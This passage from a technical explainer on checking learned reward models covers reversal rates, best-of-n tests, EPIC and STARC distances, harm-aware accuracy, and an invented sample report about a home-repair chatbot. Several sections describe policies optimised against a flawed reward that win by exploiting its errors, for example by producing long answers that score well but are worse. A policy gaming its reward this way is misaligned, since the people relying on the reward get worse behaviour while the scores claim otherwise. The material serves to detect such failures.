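The same calculation works for regions of the data, such as topics, answer lengths or pairs that mix two styles. Answers near the top of the learned ranking are worth grouping separately, because best-of-n selection chooses from them. A reversal rate near 50% means the learned reward orders answers in that group no better than chance. A much higher rate suggests it rewards the wrong feature.

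Small groups give weak evidence. If a group of n pairs contains no reversals, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, so 30 perfect pairs are compatible with a reversal rate of 10%. A simulated oracle can label extra pairs of a rare kind. To get the overall gap from such a sample, we weight each group's gap by the group's natural share w of the pairs, not by the number of pairs labelled:

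gap = Σ w × (group gap), standard error = √(Σ w² × (group standard error)²).

With enough groups, one will look bad by chance, so a suspicious result needs to be confirmed on fresh pairs. The breakdown also misses any error that doesn't correspond to the chosen groups, and any region with no pairs.

### Testing on optimised outputs

Optimising against the learned reward can produce kinds of answers that nobody thought to check. For each prompt, we generate n answers, keep the one with the highest learned reward, and pair it with an ordinary answer. The oracle labels the new pairs, and we recompute the gap and the reversals. We repeat this for n = 4, 16, 64 and 256 to see how the errors change as optimisation gets stronger. One batch of 256 answers per prompt can supply all four tests. For reinforcement learning, we take the answers from versions of the policy saved during training.

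The floor, which is the oracle's log loss, needs to be recomputed each time. An excellent answer usually beats an ordinary one, so comparing the two gives a more predictable preference and lowers the floor. The reward model's log loss can then fall too, even while the gap grows.

Some growth in the gap is harmless. Suppose true rewards have a standard deviation of 1, and the learned reward adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The best of 64 answers by learned reward then has a learned reward about 2.6 above average and a true reward about 2.1 above average. The learned reward overstates the margin, but the chosen answer is still very good. Reversed pairs, where the reward model scores the chosen answer higher but the oracle prefers the ordinary one, are more serious, particularly when the oracle's preference is strong.

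We can also use the learned reward to pick the best of 256 answers and the best of the first 64, then compare the two. The winner from all 256 always has a learned reward at least as high as the winner from the first 64. If its true reward is lower on average, the extra optimisation is making the answers worse.

Pairs of answers from the same heavily trained policy are less informative because the two answers may be nearly identical. The check also covers only the outputs that one optimiser found. A low error on freshly labelled behaviour does not guarantee a good policy either, as Tien and colleagues found with their robots.

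### EPIC distance

If we can query the true reward on any input, we can compare it with the learned reward without labels or a policy. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) proposes a distance for this called Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). It applies to rewards for transitions, where an agent in state s takes action a and arrives in state s′.

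Potential shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged, adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, where Φ is any function of the state and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. EPIC removes it by replacing each reward R with

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

The capital letters are states and actions drawn at random, and E is the average over them. If shaping lowers R(s, a, s′) by Φ(s), it lowers R(s, A, S′) by the same amount, so the subtraction cancels the change. The term with γR(s′, A, S′) likewise cancels the change from Φ(s′), and the last term removes constants. For a chatbot whose reward model scores only complete answers, this is equivalent to subtracting each prompt's average score.

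EPIC then computes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions, called the coverage distribution, and converts it into a distance:

D = √((1 − ρ)/2).

The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones. Multiplying all rewards by ten doesn't change the distance, but it can greatly increase the log loss.

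EPIC distance depends on more than ordering. Suppose the true reward r of the answers to a prompt follows a standard normal distribution, and the learned reward is eʳ. Best-of-n selection picks the same answer with either reward, but the two rewards have a correlation of only 0.76 and an EPIC distance of 0.34.

The calculation can be much faster than training policies. On a simple control task, a quick version made 25 comparisons in 17 seconds, while training policies for all the rewards took over four hours. But the quick version needed about 17 million reward queries, which are easy to run when the true reward is a formula but not when it is a large gold reward model.

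### How the coverage distribution changes the result

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC in a maze where a point must move around a wall to reach a goal. They used several methods to learn rewards from synthetic data, including comparisons labelled with the true reward. They also built a reward called Mirage. It equals the true reward except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. They measured each reward's distance from the true reward on transitions from a random policy, an expert policy and a mixture of the two.

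| Reward | Distance, random policy | Distance, expert policy | Distance, mixture | True return after policy training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from reward values | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Learned from demonstrations | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

A policy trained on the true reward had a return of −5.2. All three distributions ranked the learned rewards in the same order, which agreed with the returns. But on transitions from the random or expert policy, Mirage appeared closer to the true reward than any learned reward, even though it produced a terrible policy. Neither the random nor the expert policy often went near the false goal. The mixture did, because the expert's actions took the point around the wall and random actions took it off the direct path.

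EPIC therefore shares the gap's main weakness, since it cannot detect errors on transitions that the chosen distribution leaves out. Unlike the gap, EPIC lets us choose a broad distribution without collecting preference labels. Gleave and colleagues recommend covering all plausible transitions but leaving out impossible ones, which waste samples.

### Two different guarantees about regret

A small EPIC distance limits regret, which is the true return lost by following the best policy for the learned reward instead of the best policy for the true one. Gleave and colleagues prove that

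regret ≤ 16 × K × ‖R‖ × D / (1 − γ).

Here ‖R‖ is the overall size of the true reward, and K is the largest ratio of how often either policy makes a transition to how often that transition appears in the coverage distribution. K plays the same role as the density ratio in the earlier bound on the gap. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions.

The bound can be very loose. On a grid of nine squares with five actions, a uniform coverage distribution guarantees only that K is at most 9 × 9 × 5 = 405. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of size 1, the distance must then be below 0.0000015 to guarantee a regret of at most one unit.

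Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, object that EPIC doesn't limit regret in the way that matters. They call a distance sound if there is a constant U such that, whenever the learned reward ranks policy 2 at least as high as policy 1,

(true return of policy 1 − true return of policy 2) ≤ U × (best true return − worst true return) × D.

They prove that EPIC is not sound, and neither is any similar distance that removes only shaping and scale. They also extend the EPIC theorem from optimal policies to any two policies that the learned reward ranks in this way. The two results are compatible because the EPIC theorem compares regret with the size of the reward function, whereas soundness compares it with the difference between the best and worst returns any policy can achieve.

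For example, suppose an agent chooses left or right, and then a coin flip determines the next state. The true reward is +10 for heads and −10 for tails, plus 0.1 for left and minus 0.1 for right. The learned reward has the same values for the coin but swaps those for left and right. Since the coin dominates both rewards, their correlation is 0.9998 and the EPIC distance is only 0.01. But the agent can't influence the coin, so optimizing the learned reward makes it always go right, which is the worst policy under the true reward.

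If a coin flip also sets the starting state, K is 2, and the EPIC theorem bounds the loss at 16 × 2 × 10 × 0.01 = 3.2 per step. The actual loss is only 0.2 per step, but that is the whole difference between the best and worst policies, so the regret is as large as possible.

STARC distances fix this by averaging each reward over the next states that an action can lead to, as well as removing shaping. One version replaces the reward with

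E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)],

where V is the expected future reward under some fixed policy, such as choosing at random. The distance is then taken between the adjusted rewards after dividing each by its size. In the coin game, the averaging leaves only the rewards for left and right, which are exact opposites, so the distance is at its maximum.

Skalse and colleagues prove that all STARC distances are sound, meaning that a small distance implies low regret. They also prove the converse, that a large distance implies high regret for some pair of policies. The converse fails for EPIC, because it can give a positive distance to two rewards that rank all policies identically.

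These guarantees apply to one environment at a time, because the average over next states depends on that environment's dynamics. EPIC doesn't use the dynamics, so a single calculation can cover environments that behave differently. To calculate a STARC distance, we need to know the environment's dynamics or be able to sample from it.

On 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, EPIC's correlation with regret was 0.778, and that of a STARC distance with the same norms was 0.856. Failures as extreme as the coin game were therefore not typical of these environments. In a continuous robot-arm task, the estimated STARC distances ranked four altered rewards in the expected order. But for a reward that differed only by shaping, the estimate was 0.90 when the correct distance was zero. Skalse and colleagues suggest that the estimate was too high because it sums absolute values, which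 makes all sampling noise positive. Estimates in such tasks may therefore be suitable for ranking reward models but not for deciding whether one is close enough to the true reward.

### Projection distance

Ellis and colleagues scored their methods by log-likelihood, by EPIC and by a projection distance, which compares rewards on a fixed set of trajectories. It turns the total rewards of the trajectories into shares that add up to one,

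share of trajectory i = exp(Rᵢ) / Σ exp(Rⱼ),

and takes the ordinary Euclidean distance between the two lists of shares. With three trajectories whose true rewards are 2, 1 and 0, some distances are:

| Learned rewards | Shares | Projection distance |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0 |
| 2, 0, 1 | 0.67, 0.09, 0.24 | 0.22 |
| 4, 2, 0 | 0.87, 0.12, 0.02 | 0.25 |
| 1, 2, 0 | 0.24, 0.67, 0.09 | 0.59 |

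Swapping the best two trajectories produces a much larger distance than swapping the worst two. The distance also depends on the scale of the rewards, so doubling every reward here changes it slightly more than swapping the worst two does.

Ellis and colleagues developed a method for active reward learning that chooses questions to improve whichever measure the experimenter cares about. They compared it with the standard approach of learning as much as possible about every parameter of the reward. Their tests used artificial data, a simulated feeding robot and comments from Reddit. In each test they learned the reward in one setting and evaluated it in another, for example on a different robot arm or a different discussion forum.

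Every version of their method beat the standard approach on every measure they used. They applied EPIC only to the feeding robot, because the other two tests had no individual states and actions to compare. On the artificial data, the version designed for each measure did best on that measure. But on the Reddit comments, the version designed for log-likelihood had the better projection score too. So the best method can depend on the measure, and designing a method for a measure doesn't always give the best result on it.

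### Training a policy and finding the fault

The most expensive check is to train one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward, then score both policies with both rewards. Tien and colleagues used such a comparison to tell a wrong reward from a failed optimiser. The possible results are:

| Policy trained on the learned reward, compared with the other policy | What this suggests |
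|---|---|
| About the same true reward | No fault found in this environment |
| Lower true reward, higher learned reward | The learned reward is wrong |
| Lower true reward, lower learned reward | The optimiser failed |

Even if the optimiser failed, the learned reward may also be wrong, because a better optimiser might find a bad policy that scores even higher under it. To check, we can take the policy trained on the true reward and continue training it on the learned one. If its learned reward rises while its true reward falls, the learned reward is wrong as well.

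Good results in one environment can also be misleading. Gleave and colleagues describe a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and an agent that has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The agent correctly goes to A, but if A becomes unavailable, it goes to C, the worst option. Testing in a changed environment, such as a maze with the wall moved, can reveal such errors.

The test should also use a new policy trained from scratch on the learned reward. Some methods that learn from demonstrations train a policy alongside the reward. In Gleave and colleagues' maze, two such policies had true returns of −5.4 and −5.1, close to the −5.2 of a policy trained on the true reward, but new policies trained on the same two learned rewards had returns of −27.3 and −30.7.

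### Harm-aware accuracy

A policy trained on the true reward is a useful comparison, but it isn't always the best that the optimiser can achieve. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that some errors in the learned reward can speed up training. They study policy gradient methods, the family that includes PPO. In their simplified model, an answer's score inside the policy grows at the rate

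(probability of the answer) × (its reward − the policy's average reward).

Suppose the average reward is 0.2. If a mediocre answer has a reward of 0.5 and a probability of 10%, its probability grows at a rate of 0.03. If an excellent answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.1%, its probability grows at a rate of only 0.0008. The policy can therefore settle on the mediocre answer for a very long time. A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre answer a low score prevents this.

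Ordinary accuracy counts all reversed pairs equally. Shang and colleagues propose a harm-aware accuracy that ignores a reversed pair if the reward model scores the rejected answer below its average score for the policy's own answers. Training usually won't make such an answer more likely, so the mistake should do little harm. Computing this accuracy requires a sample of the policy's answers but no policy training.

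To test it, they trained four language models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on each of 13 reward models, and measured the improvement with a separate gold reward model. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but the rank correlations were all below 0.4, and some were negative. Giving more weight to answers that the policy was likely to produce didn't consistently help.

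With only 13 reward models, a rank correlation has a standard error of roughly 0.3 if there is no true relationship, so each result is uncertain. Shang and colleagues found similar trends with another set of prompts and another gold model, so the advantage of harm-aware accuracy is less likely to be due to chance.

Harm-aware accuracy can also overrate a reward model. If the model scores every test answer below the policy's average, its harm-aware accuracy is 100%, whatever order it puts the answers in. This could happen when the test answers come from a much weaker chatbot than the policy, so harm-aware accuracy should accompany ordinary accuracy, not replace it.

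### A sample report on an invented reward model

All the numbers in this example are invented. Engineers have trained a reward model for a chatbot that answers questions about home repairs. A gold reward model acts as the oracle and samples labels with the logistic rule. The test set contains 10,000 pairs whose prompts did not appear in training.

The reward model's log loss is 0.555. That is better than the 0.693 of a coin flip, but we can't tell how good it is without knowing the preference oracle's log loss.

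The floor is 0.543, so the gap is 0.012. The engineers computed the gap from the oracle's probabilities, with a standard error of 0.0007. A gap of this size could still lower accuracy by up to 15.5 percentage points, even though the reward model has made 92% of the possible improvement over a coin flip.

Next, they break the errors down by strength. For simplicity, the oracle's probability for the better answer takes only four values:

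| Oracle's probability | Share of pairs | Gap in this group | Pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 40% | 0.006 | 30% |
| 0.70 | 30% | 0.012 | 8% |
| 0.90 | 25% | 0.012 | 1% |
| 0.99 | 5% | 0.060 | 4% |

Most of the reversals are near-ties, and together they lower accuracy by only 2.6 points, which makes the reward model look even better. Oddly, though, it reverses the strongest preferences more often than those at 0.90. Of the 45 reversed pairs in the two strongest groups, 31 include an answer of more than 500 words, although only 100 of the 10,000 test pairs do. The reward model therefore looks good on ordinary answers but unreliable on long ones.

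The engineers then pair optimised answers with ordinary ones:

| Answer paired with an ordinary one | Answers over 500 words | Gap | Pairs with a preference of 0.90 or more reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another ordinary answer | 0.5% | 0.012 | 0.45% |
| Best of 16 | 3% | 0.055 | 0.6% |
| Best of 256 | 22% | 0.80 | 7% |

With 16 candidates, serious mistakes are still rare. With 256, long answers often win, and the gap is larger than for a model that always predicts 50%. The reward model seems safe only for light optimisation.

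Finally, they measure how much optimisation raises the true reward above that of the original chatbot:

| Method | Using the learned reward | Using the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 16 | +1.6 | +2.0 |
| Best of 256 | +1.8 | +3.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | −0.8 | +2.9 |

Best-of-16 selection achieves 80% of the possible improvement. Using 256 candidates adds little, and reinforcement learning leaves the chatbot worse than it started. The learned reward scores the policy trained on it 9.0 on average and the much better policy trained on the true reward 2.6, so the problem is the learned reward, not the optimiser.

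The engineers can use this reward model to choose the best of 16 answers. Before using it for reinforcement learning, they should train it on more comparisons that include long answers, then repeat the checks on new pairs and with a new policy.
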